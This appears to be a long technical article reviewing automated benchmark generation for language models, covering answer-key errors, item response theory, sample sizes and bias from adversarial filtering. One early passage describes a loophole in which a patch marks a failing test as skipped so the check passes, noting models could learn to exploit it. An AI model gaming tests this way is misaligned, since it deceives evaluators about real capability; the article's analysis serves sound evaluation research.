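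Bouzenia and Pradel asked BenchMeUp for 50 tasks in each of four areas: repairing programs, reproducing reported issues, tuning compilers and fixing warnings from code-checking tools. Generating a task took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 on average. They then checked whether each task had a real source, matched the specification, had a working environment and produced the expected result. BenchMeUp produced 198 tasks, of which 180 (91%) met all the criteria. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, given the same specifications, produced 200 tasks, of which 10 met all the criteria.

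The comparison somewhat favours BenchMeUp, because Codex used only the cheaper DeepSeek model and spent $0.07 per task. That can't explain the whole difference, since both systems used the same model to build the tasks, and only 30 of the 91 Codex tasks that had all the required files could be built. The shared plan and the repeated tests in fresh containers probably explain most of the difference at this stage.

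A task can run successfully and still be invalid. When Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 tasks by hand, they found three invalid ones, including one whose test had nothing to do with the reported issue. Six tasks had a loophole in the combined check command. For example, a patch could mark the failing test as skipped, and the command would accept the patch because no test had failed. A model trained or selected on such a benchmark could learn to use the loophole.

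The tasks also separate some models, even though they weren't selected to do so. Of 47 usable bugs, a repair tool produced plausible fixes for 37 with GPT-5 mini and 22 with the smaller GPT-5 nano. But BenchMeUp doesn't set the difficulty of real bugs, so it can supply fresh tasks without ensuring that they are hard for the best models.

### Evolving test functions for numerical optimisers

In numerical optimisation, a benchmark item can be a mathematical function. The algorithm being tested searches for the function's lowest value by trying different inputs, without seeing the formula. People wrote all 24 functions in CoCo-BBOB, a widely used benchmark. *Evolution of Benchmark* (Wang, Ma et al., ICML 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write new functions as short Python programs.

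The search has two goals. A function should resemble the problems that people want to solve, and it should separate the algorithms.

similarity = 1 / (1 + d/σ²)

separation = standard deviation of the algorithms' average results

Here d is the distance from the new function to the most similar target problem, based on 16 numerical features of its shape, and σ sets the scale. For separation, ten algorithms each run ten times on the function, and the program rescales the best values they find to between 0 and 1.

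The search keeps 32 functions, each with a different balance between the two goals. In every generation, DeepSeek compares pairs of functions and their scores, writes down what seems to have helped or hurt, and uses these notes to write a new version. After ten generations, the search returns the functions that no other function beats on both goals.

One function began as a symmetric, wavy surface. DeepSeek made it asymmetric, which separated the algorithms better but made the function less similar to the targets. It then removed the asymmetry and added a valley with a strength of 0.9. That also changed the surface too much, so by the tenth generation DeepSeek had lowered the strength to 0.2.

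The paper presents the first goal as a way to increase diversity, but the formula rewards only closeness to the nearest target, so all 24 functions could score highly even if they resembled the same target. Diversity has to come from the range of balances and from the starting prompts, which suggest different kinds of surface. The separation score also has a weakness, because the rescaling can make a tiny but consistent difference between algorithms count as much as a large one.

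The new functions varied more evenly in how strongly they separated the algorithms than those in CoCo-BBOB, most of which separated them only weakly. However, this comparison used the same ten algorithms that guided the search, so it doesn't show that the new functions would separate other algorithms.

The functions may be more useful as fast substitutes for slow problems. Wang and colleagues evolved one set to resemble route planning for drones and used it to train optimisers that learn from experience. For one optimiser, a training step took about 3 seconds, compared with 30 minutes on the real problem. Performance improved in most comparisons, though not always clearly. One optimiser scored 0.848 on drone planning after training on the evolved set and 0.838 after training on CoCo-BBOB, a difference well within the reported variation.

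This field avoids one of the main difficulties in testing language models, errors in the written answer key, because running a function gives its value directly. A function can still be unrepresentative or uninteresting, but the search can't raise its score by marking correct answers as wrong.

### What the four systems search and check

The systems give a model control over different parts of the process, and they use different evidence to decide what to change.

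| System | What changes | Feedback | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBench-Harness | The harness's instructions and settings, and the tasks | Two models' scores and failure reports | Trial answers for each scoring program; ratings by the designer model |
| BenchHarness | Guidance for writing items | One weaker model's errors, after checking the keys | Model review of each item, then human review of the finished tests |
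| BenchMeUp | The rules, plan and scripts for each benchmark | Failed builds and tests, but no model's score on the benchmark | Every script run again in a fresh container |
| Evolution of Benchmark | The code of each test function | Similarity to target problems and separation of ten algorithms | Whether the code runs |

Only MetaBench-Harness repeatedly edits the harness in response to test scores. Of the three systems that produce tasks with answers, it also has the lowest share of tasks that passed checks, at 70%, compared with 91% for BenchMeUp and 98% for BenchHarness. These figures aren't directly comparable because the checks differ, and the 70% includes whether a task measures the intended skill. Still, the system optimised most for difficulty has the most doubtful tasks, as one would expect when model failures raise the reward.

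The main reason to optimise a harness instead of a set of items is that a good harness should produce another sound and difficult benchmark from new seeds or for newer models, without repeating the whole search. Chen and colleagues return the final harness along with the benchmark, but they optimise one harness for coding and another for mathematics, and don't test either on a new subject or a stronger pair of models.

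*AutoSciBench* (2026) gives some evidence that lessons can carry over. The system builds tests for scientific agents, revises each task based on how agents solve it, and uses lessons from earlier revisions to propose new tasks. Those lessons led to harder tasks, with average accuracy 22.4 points lower than on human-made benchmarks in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. The generated tasks also received higher quality ratings. However, the lessons came from the same kind of work they were applied to, whereas a harness would have to keep producing hard tasks after the models had changed.

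## Where the correct answers come from

A search that rewards difficulty only works if the answer keys are right on the questions that models get wrong. Otherwise a question with a wrong key looks the same as a hard one. Writing a question together with its answer can be much easier than answering it, so a designer model can sometimes write correct keys for questions it couldn't answer itself. For example, a model that can multiply but can't factorise large numbers can pick two primes, 10,007 and 10,009, multiply them to get 100,160,063, and ask for the factors. This matters most when testing the strongest models, because there may be no more capable model to write their questions.

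### Setting questions that are hard to solve

A program that computes the answer is one advantage a designer can have. AutoBencher uses Python code to get the answers to its mathematics questions, and BeTaL's grid generator computes each particle's final position. The answer can still be wrong if the program doesn't match the wording of the question. For example, if a question asks how many multiples of 5 there are from 10 to 50 inclusive, the Python expression range(10, 50, 5) stops at 45 and gives 8, but the correct answer is 9.

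A second program can catch some of these errors. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote programming-contest problems, each with an efficient solution and a slow one that tries every possibility. The system rejected any problem whose two solutions disagreed on a test, and 94% of the problems that passed were correct. The same model wrote both solutions, so the check can miss a mistake they share.

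In the factorisation example, the designer starts from a solution and then writes the question. TRACE does this too, since its agent explores the web before writing the question. Starting from a solution guarantees that one exists, but not that it is the only one. A designer that starts from x = 3 might write the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and record 3 as the correct answer, although 2 is also a solution. Scoring responses by substituting them into the equation would avoid this problem, because both solutions would be accepted.

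The designer may also have documents or tools that the tested model lacks, such as the Wikipedia articles in AutoBencher, or existing human-written labels, as in BenchHarness. Errors in the source then become errors in the answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong keys in seven benchmarks. They found that reasoning errors from GSM8K and faulty keys from MMLU-Pro had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants.

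A designer can also plant a fault in a correct solution and ask the model to find it. The designer knows where the fault is, but the fault may not change the result. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested 180 variants of planted errors in medical physics calculations, each with 500 sets of numbers. For 73 of the variants, at least one set of numbers gave a final answer still within the marking tolerance, so a grader that checked only the answer would have missed the error. Land and Bikel found a similar problem in tests that involve choosing the better of two responses. The response with the planted error is supposed to be worse, but it can still be better if the other is too brief.

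For programming tasks, a test suite can accept any program that behaves correctly, including one its designer did not anticipate. It can also wrongly accept an incorrect program or reject a correct one. Zhou and colleagues ran nearly 196,000 human-written programs through several test suites and compared the results with the official verdicts from programming contests.

| Test suite | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
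|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| TACO | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| HardTests | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| AutoCode | 14.1% | 3.7% |

Many of the wrongful rejections came from invalid test inputs, which can crash a correct program. AutoCode uses a separate program to remove such inputs, which helps explain its lower error rate. On 720 newer problems, both of its error rates were close to 1%. The two sets of results aren't comparable, though, because a newer model wrote the tests for the newer problems and the submissions came from language models.

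A proof checker, such as Lean, does the same job for mathematics. The designer can state a theorem without having a proof, and the checker will accept any valid proof of it. But it checks proofs only against the formal statement, which may differ from what the designer meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a statement that looks true on paper can be false when formalized. Every model would then fail to prove it, and the item would seem extremely hard. Asking for either a proof or a disproof reduces this risk.

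A designer can even use open problems, as long as a program can check a proposed solution. An item might ask for a way to fit 17 unit squares into a smaller outer square than the best known arrangement needs. The program only has to check that the unit squares don't overlap and to measure the outer square. The best known arrangement may already be the best possible, in which case no model can beat it. The item would still be useful if the designer scored each model by the size of its outer square instead of by whether it beat the record.

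### Keys that rest on a model's judgement

Many questions allow none of these checks, so generators often rely on models to agree on an answer, correct their own answers, or judge whether a key is right. Agreement is weak evidence when models often make the same mistakes. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested 16 model configurations three times per problem. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have made it the key. On a problem about water vapour, 21 runs left out the same factor, while at most 12 got the answer right. The study therefore uses a textbook's printed answers as keys wherever they exist.

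Self-correction also has limits. Before settling on checks after each step for BenchMaker, Yuan and colleagues had the model judge each finished item and revise any it flagged as doubtful. This helped a little in mathematics and hardly at all in language understanding.

Judge models seem more likely to doubt a correct answer key when the question is hard, which matters for difficult benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues asked o3-mini to rate the answer keys of MATH, a set of competition problems whose keys should nearly all be right. The judge wrote longer analyses for harder questions and tended to give lower ratings when its analysis was longer, though both correlations were weak.

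Published error rates for generated items are often fairly low. About 2% of BenchHarness's items were faulty, as were 6% of AutoCode's problems and 7.5% of the BenchMaker items that people reviewed. But these figures describe whole sets of accepted items, and a search that keeps only the items models fail can have a much higher share of faulty ones.

### How failures concentrate broken items

Suppose that a share e of the candidate items have wrong keys, and that a model answers a share a of the sound items correctly but always fails the broken ones. With 1,000 candidates and e = 5%, there are 50 broken items and 950 sound ones. A model with a = 90% fails 95 of the sound items and all 50 of the broken ones. If the search keeps these 145 failures, 34% of them are broken. In general,

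broken share among failures = e / ( e + (1 − e)(1 − a) )

Broken items make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures. A model with a = 98% fails 19 of the sound items and all 50 broken ones, so 72% of its failures are on broken items. The table shows this share for other values.

| Wrong keys among candidates (e) | a = 50% | a = 90% | a = 98% | a = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% | 50% |
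| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% | 92% |

If 72% of the resulting benchmark's items are broken, a model that solves every sound item scores only 28%. The benchmark could then look very successful, because models appear to have plenty of room to improve. Requiring several models to fail an item has much the same effect as using one stronger model, because few sound items are too hard for all of them.

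The formula assumes that models always fail broken items, but a model may match a wrong key by guessing, by making the same mistake, or because it saw the key in training. If models fail only a share c of the broken items, the formula becomes ec / (ec + (1 − e)(1 − a)). With e = 5%, a = 98% and c = 50%, broken items still account for 57% of failures.

The best measurements come from image recognition. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that people have relabelled twice. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. Among the images on which all 66 classifiers in one test were marked wrong, 61% were mislabelled, even though this group contained only about a fifth of all the mislabelled images. Only 11% of the group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is what a benchmark builder would want.

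Guo also tested CIFAR-10, a simpler set in which only 0.8% of the labels differ from most people's judgement. The best classifier got 0.8% of the images wrong. The strictest filters built from the most accurate classifiers left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels. The formula predicts this pattern for strong models because they rarely fail correctly labelled items.

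*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from text too. It describes a method that estimates a model's performance from a small number of selected items. The method failed in one test on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, when a model with 70 billion parameters helped choose the items. Of the 45 items on which the tested model gave the recorded label the lowest probability, 75% had wrong labels. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, chose items well in the same test.

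### Wrong keys in human-written benchmarks

People also write broken items, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that these can be concentrated among the items a model fails. Of the items that o3 did not solve consistently, 59.4% were faulty, even though three experts had checked each one before the benchmark's release. These faulty items make up only 16% of the whole benchmark, but the 362 items that the audit did not cover may include more.

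The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited items, was a test that passed only if the fix was written in a particular way. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. One task describes a single bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

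OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. A model can therefore pass a broken item because it saw the solution in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew this advice after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken ones, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

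Even so, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some of the faults instead make a task too easy, because the tests don't cover all of the requested feature and an incomplete repair can pass. Reviewing only the tasks that models fail would miss these faults.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sent a question to expert reviewers only if leading models had failed to answer it correctly. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and the final test has 2,500 questions. The reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

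*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong* (2025) reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research. The audit found that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. Phan and colleagues later had experts check a similar set of questions and put the figure at about 18%.

A larger review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. It kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some repairs changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the items whose question or answer key had changed and by 10 points on the whole text-only test, which implies that these items make up about a quarter of the test. By the formula, if reviewers had removed nothing, an error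 rate of only 5% among the original 70,000 attempts would be enough for a quarter of the 13,000 failures to be broken.

### Effects on rankings

Wrong answer keys may distort models' rankings less than they distort their scores. Yuan and colleagues argue that if two models are equally likely to match a wrong key, such keys can't reverse their true order. They conclude that a certain amount of error does not affect the statistical significance of a ranking.

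Wrong answer keys make the gap between models smaller and harder to detect. Suppose two models solve 90% and 80% of the correctly keyed items on a 500-item test. If all the keys are correct, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors. If 70% of the keys are wrong and both models are marked wrong on all of those items, their scores are 27% and 24%, and the gap is only 1.1 standard errors.

Models may also differ in how often they match wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model that scores responses during training, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, the wrong labels gave it an unfair advantage.

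### Finding and removing broken items

The most direct remedy is for experts to review the items that models fail, but this gets more expensive as models improve. Suppose 5% of candidates are broken and the goal is 500 sound, difficult items. If a model solves 90% of sound items, the generator has to produce about 5,300 candidates, and experts have to review about 760 failures. If the model solves 98%, those numbers rise to about 26,000 and 1,800.

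Reviewers also miss errors. Guo tested an annotator on images with known labels, and the annotator missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones. If experts missed the same share of broken items in the 98% case, 43% of the items they accepted would still be broken. Tests like Guo's are worth including in any review because they measure how reliable the reviewers are.

Careful human selection can still greatly reduce the share of wrong labels. For ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a classifier had got wrong, people picked out the clear pictures of single objects. In a sample of the finished set, Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images that could be decided, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet's own images without this human selection, the rate was 24%.

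A cheaper approach is to have several models solve each item independently and send it for review if they disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for a 25-question multiple-choice exam in high-school statistics, reviewing every question on which at most one model matched the key, and found two wrong keys. Land and Bikel look more specifically for items on which stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the key. Of the 200 items that best fitted this pattern, 95% had wrong keys, although GPT-5.4 made the final judgement on each key.

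These methods work less well on the items that a strict search keeps. Land and Bikel's method needs some models to match the key and others not to, so it can't assess an item that every model gets wrong. Judge models can also miss the same errors. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check the ImageNet-A sample, and they agreed on only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found.

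Items with a known solution help separate a model's failures from faults in the scoring. BenchMeUp, for example, requires the developers' repair to pass its tests. If strong models fail many items that people have solved in the same format, the instructions or the scoring program may be at fault. The environmental science study also checks whether a failed response would match the answer key after reordering the values, changing a sign or converting the units.

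A designer could keep only the items that at least one model has solved. This would remove many broken items, but also any sound ones that are too hard for every current model. For example, *MeditronFO* (2026) describes 180,725 medical questions generated for training. For 7.7% of them, or about 14,000, the model never reached the recorded answer in eight attempts. Presumably some of those answers are wrong and some of the questions are hard, but the attempts alone can't show which.

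Reviewers who find a broken item can repair it or withdraw it. Withdrawal is simpler, but a strict standard can remove most of a benchmark. Guo started with 5,735 ImageNet images that most of the classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 that showed only the labelled object according to both relabellings. This removed more than 90% of the set. The average accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% to 44%, so the remaining images were still hard.

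Repair keeps more of the benchmark but takes more work. For Humanity's Last Exam, two expert teams independently proposed corrections to each repairable item, and a third group chose or combined them. An item qualified only if it could be corrected without changing what it was meant to test. Repair also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original text-only exam and 43.3% on the repaired one, and a reader unaware of the repairs could mistake the difference for progress.

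## Testing difficulty and discrimination

A benchmark with correct answer keys can still reveal little about which model is better. Suppose one test has 50 items that a model always solves and 50 that it never solves, while another has 100 items, each of which it solves half the time. The model averages 50% on both, so both would meet a 50% target. A slightly stronger model would score higher on the second test but probably still get 50% on the first, because it can't improve on the easy items and the hard ones are still too hard for it.

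### Item response theory

Item response theory makes this precise. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The larger a is, the more steeply P rises with ability around that point.

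In the second test, every item has a difficulty equal to the first model's ability. With a = 1, a model 0.5 units stronger has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) of answering each item correctly, so its expected score is about 62%. In the first test, suppose the easy items are 10 units below the first model's ability and the hard ones 10 units above. The stronger model's expected score is then less than a hundredth of a percentage point higher than the first model's.

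The theory also gives the amount of information that an item provides about a model's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. The 100 matched items provide 0.25 each, or 25 in all, so the standard error is 0.2 units. The table shows how many items are needed for the same precision when they are easier or harder for the model, with a = 1.

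| Chance of solving each item | Information per item | Items for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% or 2% | 0.02 | 1,276 |

A test provides as little information about the best models when they have a 2% chance of answering each item correctly as when they have a 98% chance. Doubling an item's discrimination, a, makes it four times as informative about models whose ability matches its difficulty, but narrows the range of abilities over which it is informative. For a model whose ability is two units below the item's difficulty, an item with a = 2 provides less information than one with a = 1.

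Real benchmarks often have few or no items at some levels of difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated item difficulties in 25 benchmarks, using a simpler version of the theory in which all items discriminate equally. They put the difficulties on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for gaps. On each of the 30-item AIME tests from 2024 to 2026, the five widest gaps cover about half the scale. HumanEval has many more items, but a single gap still covers 16.5% of the scale.

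Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within such a gap in difficulty, its score can stay the same however often the test is repeated. This is a milder form of the problem with the 50 easy and 50 hard items. The proof allows for a model that improves at only one level of difficulty. But in the statistical model they fitted to the benchmarks, a stronger model does better on every item, so a gap would make the improvement harder to detect without hiding it completely.

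They also built BenchFill, which has a language model rewrite existing items to fill the gaps. It tries up to 128 rewrites per gap, runs models of known ability on each, and keeps the one whose estimated difficulty is closest to the middle of the gap. Across eight benchmarks, the chosen items missed their target difficulty by an average of 0.005 on the scale, compared with 0.048 for rewriting without this guidance. The true misses are probably larger because, as in BeTaL's search, choosing the best of many noisy estimates favours items whose estimates land near the target by chance.

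Filling gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty helps only if the range extends high enough to test the strongest models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied item response theory to 11 benchmarks and found that their hardest items were too easy to challenge the most advanced models of the time.

### How many items a comparison needs

Even well-matched items give noisy scores. If two models take separate sets of independent items, the number of items each needs before a gap between their scores p₁ and p₂ is significant at the usual 95% level is

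n = 1.96² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 720 items per model for scores of 60% and 65%, and about 125 for the 50% and 62% in the opening example. Even 100 perfectly matched items would therefore not quite be enough in that example.

These numbers are also optimistic. If the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, so a 720-item test has only an even chance of detecting it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 1,470 items.

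When models score near 50%, a 30-item test can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on the 30 mathematics items that MetaBench-Harness produced, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Giving both models the same items usually reduces the number needed. Items that both models solve, or both fail, don't affect the gap between them, so only the items on which they disagree matter. If d is the share of items that exactly one of the models solves, and g is the gap, then

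n = 1.96² × (d − g²) / g²

Two models scoring 60% and 65% would disagree on 47% of the items if their answers were unrelated, and the formula would again give about 720 items. If they disagree on 20%, about 300 items are enough, and if they disagree on 10%, about 150. On a 30-item test, two models that disagree on six items differ significantly only if the same model is right on all six, which is a gap of 20 points.

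Pairing doesn't help when all the items are equally difficult, as in the idealised test. It also doesn't help with items that both models always solve, since these add neither noise nor signal to the comparison. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference between models, its standard error, and the correlation between their scores, so readers can see how much the pairing helped.

All these figures treat items as independent and ignore variation between runs. *evalci* (2026) points out that when a model samples its answers at random, its scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, a comparison needs four times as many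 items.

### Measuring discrimination

The simplest measure of a benchmark's discrimination is how widely the models' scores spread. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) uses the spread among the ten best models released in the previous 12 months, because differences among weak or old models don't help in choosing between the leaders. By this measure, HumanEval and MBPP stopped discriminating early, while versions of LiveCodeBench still discriminated in mid-2026, despite the benchmark's high saturation index.

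The spread of model scores is a seriously flawed target for automated design because noise increases it. If ten equally good models took a 30-item test and each had an even chance of answering each item correctly, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The separability score that Li and colleagues use in AutoBencher has the same flaw.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the Arena-Hard test, accounts for the noise with a measure called "separability with confidence." The measure resamples the items many times and records how consistently the same model wins each pairing. In the opening example, the stronger model would win in about 96% of resamples of the matched test. On the test with 50 easy and 50 hard items, the two models would tie almost every time.

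Other measures work on single items. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the AI conference AAAI, analysed the answers of 213 models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Its statistical model assumes that a language model either knows an item or doesn't. Each option has some baseline appeal, and knowing the item adds an amount d to the appeal of the correct one. If four options are equally appealing, a model that doesn't know the item picks the correct one 25% of the time. A model that knows the item picks it 75% of the time if d = 2.2, but only 11% of the time if d = −1, so more capable models do worse on items with negative d.

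On MuSR, GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro, a high proportion of items had a negative d. When Wang and colleagues divided each benchmark into five groups by discrimination, rankings from the highest group had an average correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, while rankings from the lowest group were sometimes negatively correlated with it. This check is partly circular because the same items help determine the full ranking.

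The method can also reduce the number of items needed for testing. It estimated models' scores on the whole of MMLU-Pro with an average error of 1.2%, using 2.5% of the items. *Benchmark2* (2026) also reports comparable results using 35% of the items across 15 benchmarks. A small subset is useful for tracking a model during training, but an error of 1.2% is too large to rank the top models on a saturated test such as LiveBench.

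*The Measure of All Measures*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, treats hardness, separability and diversity as separate metrics, so a benchmark can't make up for poor separability by being hard. It also proposes a leaderboard index that gives more credit for solving hard items. The index needs reliable answer keys, because a model that happened to match a wrong key would receive extra credit.

### Finding differences on a saturated test

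When top models all get the same items right, their answers may still differ in quality. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to detect these differences without writing new items. They took eight models with close scores on each of four benchmarks and had GPT-5.5 compare the models' answers in a knockout tournament.

For each item, GPT-5.5 first sorts the answers into rough tiers, which determine the starting pairs. It then compares the answers in each pair on fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and on a checklist. The checklist becomes more detailed in later rounds, where the remaining answers are harder to tell apart. On one HumanEval item, the starting checklist covered only whether the code handled details that the tests didn't check. A later version included whether the code checked all three inputs and rejected decimals such as 3.0, where the task called for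 integers.

SEAL's rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings from comparing every pair of answers, and both methods put the same model first on all four benchmarks. SEAL needed about 12 model calls per item instead of 28. But GPT-5.5 was the judge in both methods, so the agreement shows only that SEAL's tournament closely approximates the rankings GPT-5.5 produces when it compares every pair. The LASR Labs study of saturated tests had a stronger check because it compared its judge's predictions with scores on harder items.

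The new ranking may also measure something different from the original. On GSM8K, the original score depends only on the final number, while SEAL's ranking also depends on whether the reasoning is sound, complete and clear. That ranking may help someone who wants clear explanations, but it doesn't show which model is better at solving the problems. The HumanEval example is more convincing because the checklist found a possible error that the original tests had missed. A benchmark builder could turn that check into a new test that doesn't need a judge.

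### Items selected against particular models

Selecting items that certain models fail can make a benchmark unfair to those models and their relatives. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and four language-understanding benchmarks. They used each model in turn as an adversary, training many simple classifiers on its internal representations, removing the items that these classifiers tended to get right, and testing all 18 models on the rest.

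Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. But the order of the models changed from one adversary to the next, and all but the weakest models fell several places when the filter used their own base model. Some of this instability is expected, because the scores were so close that a few items could change a model's rank. The remaining items were also those on which human annotators disagreed most, so the rankings depended heavily on disputed answers.

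Phang and colleagues suggested combining several adversaries to reduce the effect on any one of them. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, has since measured how well this works. Suppose four models attempt each item, and the filter keeps items that fewer than half of them solve. If exactly one of the other three models solves an item, the filter keeps it when model A fails and removes it when A succeeds. A's influence on the filter can therefore lower its score on the finished test but never raise it, provided that the test scores the same answers A gave during filtering.

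Li estimated this penalty by comparing a model's score on items chosen with its vote to its score on items chosen when an outside model voted in its place. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the average penalty was 4.07 points with eight models in the pool and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

A larger pool reduces the bias, but many automated systems use very small ones. ArenaBencher takes feedback from three models at a time and MetaBench-Harness from two. Li's results imply penalties of about 8 to 10 points for pools of four. The automated systems use different selection rules, so that range is only a rough guide to the bias in their tests.

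Generating new answers removes only part of the penalty. When Li filtered BigCodeBench using answers to one prompt format and scored the models on their answers to another, about a third of the penalty remained. The bias also affects related models. Filling half of an eight-model pool with models from one family lowered the scores of that family's other models by 0.66 points compared with a more varied pool, and this extra penalty didn't shrink as the pool grew.

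MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark, removed MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were Llama 2 models. Li found results on the original questions for five of the eight. As a group, these five scored 1.68 points lower on the questions MMLU-Pro kept than other models of similar ability. The gap was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b, while Yi-6B scored about a point higher than expected. MMLU-Pro also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

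The effect on rankings was smaller. Among 35 systems that scored clearly above chance on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than removing questions at random would cause. When Li added models descended from the eight, 36 pairs clearly changed order, and in every one the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. A filtered benchmark may therefore rank unrelated models fairly even when it penalises relatives of the models used to build it.

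*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) shows the same pattern with more recent models. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to test whether models can spot grammatical errors, and a sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five models. The team left the developers' most advanced models out of these five to avoid building a test around their particular weaknesses.

Burkert and colleagues then scored each model family only on sentences that would have qualified without that family's model in the pool. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. These are large differences, since the best model scored only 0.36 on the test. Two later versions of xAI's Grok were also at a disadvantage, although neither had been in the pool. The scores of Google's and OpenAI's models, which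 lead the ranking, barely changed.

Items chosen because a weaker model fails them may not challenge stronger models. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of finding errors in medical reasoning, has a hard subset built partly from questions that GPT-4o mini got wrong in all eight attempts. On average, nine frontier models scored only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test.

### A validation procedure

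These results suggest the following checks before anyone uses a generated benchmark to compare models.

1. **Generate fresh items.** Fix the settings or harness first, then produce items that no model attempted during the search. New items remove the bias from choosing the best round, but not a preference for kinds of item that the feedback models find hard.

2. **Choose held-out models before seeing any scores.** They should come from developers whose models gave no feedback, because later versions of a feedback model can inherit its disadvantage. At least one should be stronger than every model used for feedback, to show whether the test leaves room for improvement. Li recommends reporting any models that took part in the selection, and their relatives, separately from the rest.

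3. **Set the number of items from the smallest gap that matters.** A pilot run shows how often similar models disagree, and the paired formula then gives the number of items. Resampling whole groups of related items, instead of single items, gives more honest intervals. Repeated runs show how much each model varies.

4. **Look for items that rank models the wrong way round.** Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* flags items that don't correlate positively with the total score and gives them to a language model for a first review. The amount of work varies widely. The statistical check that Land and Bikel use flagged fewer than 1% of the items in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, but 12% in one coding subset of RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Dropping every item outside a narrow range of difficulty can go too far. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) found that the narrowest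 filters left too few items for a fitted difficulty model to beat a simple baseline on held-out data.

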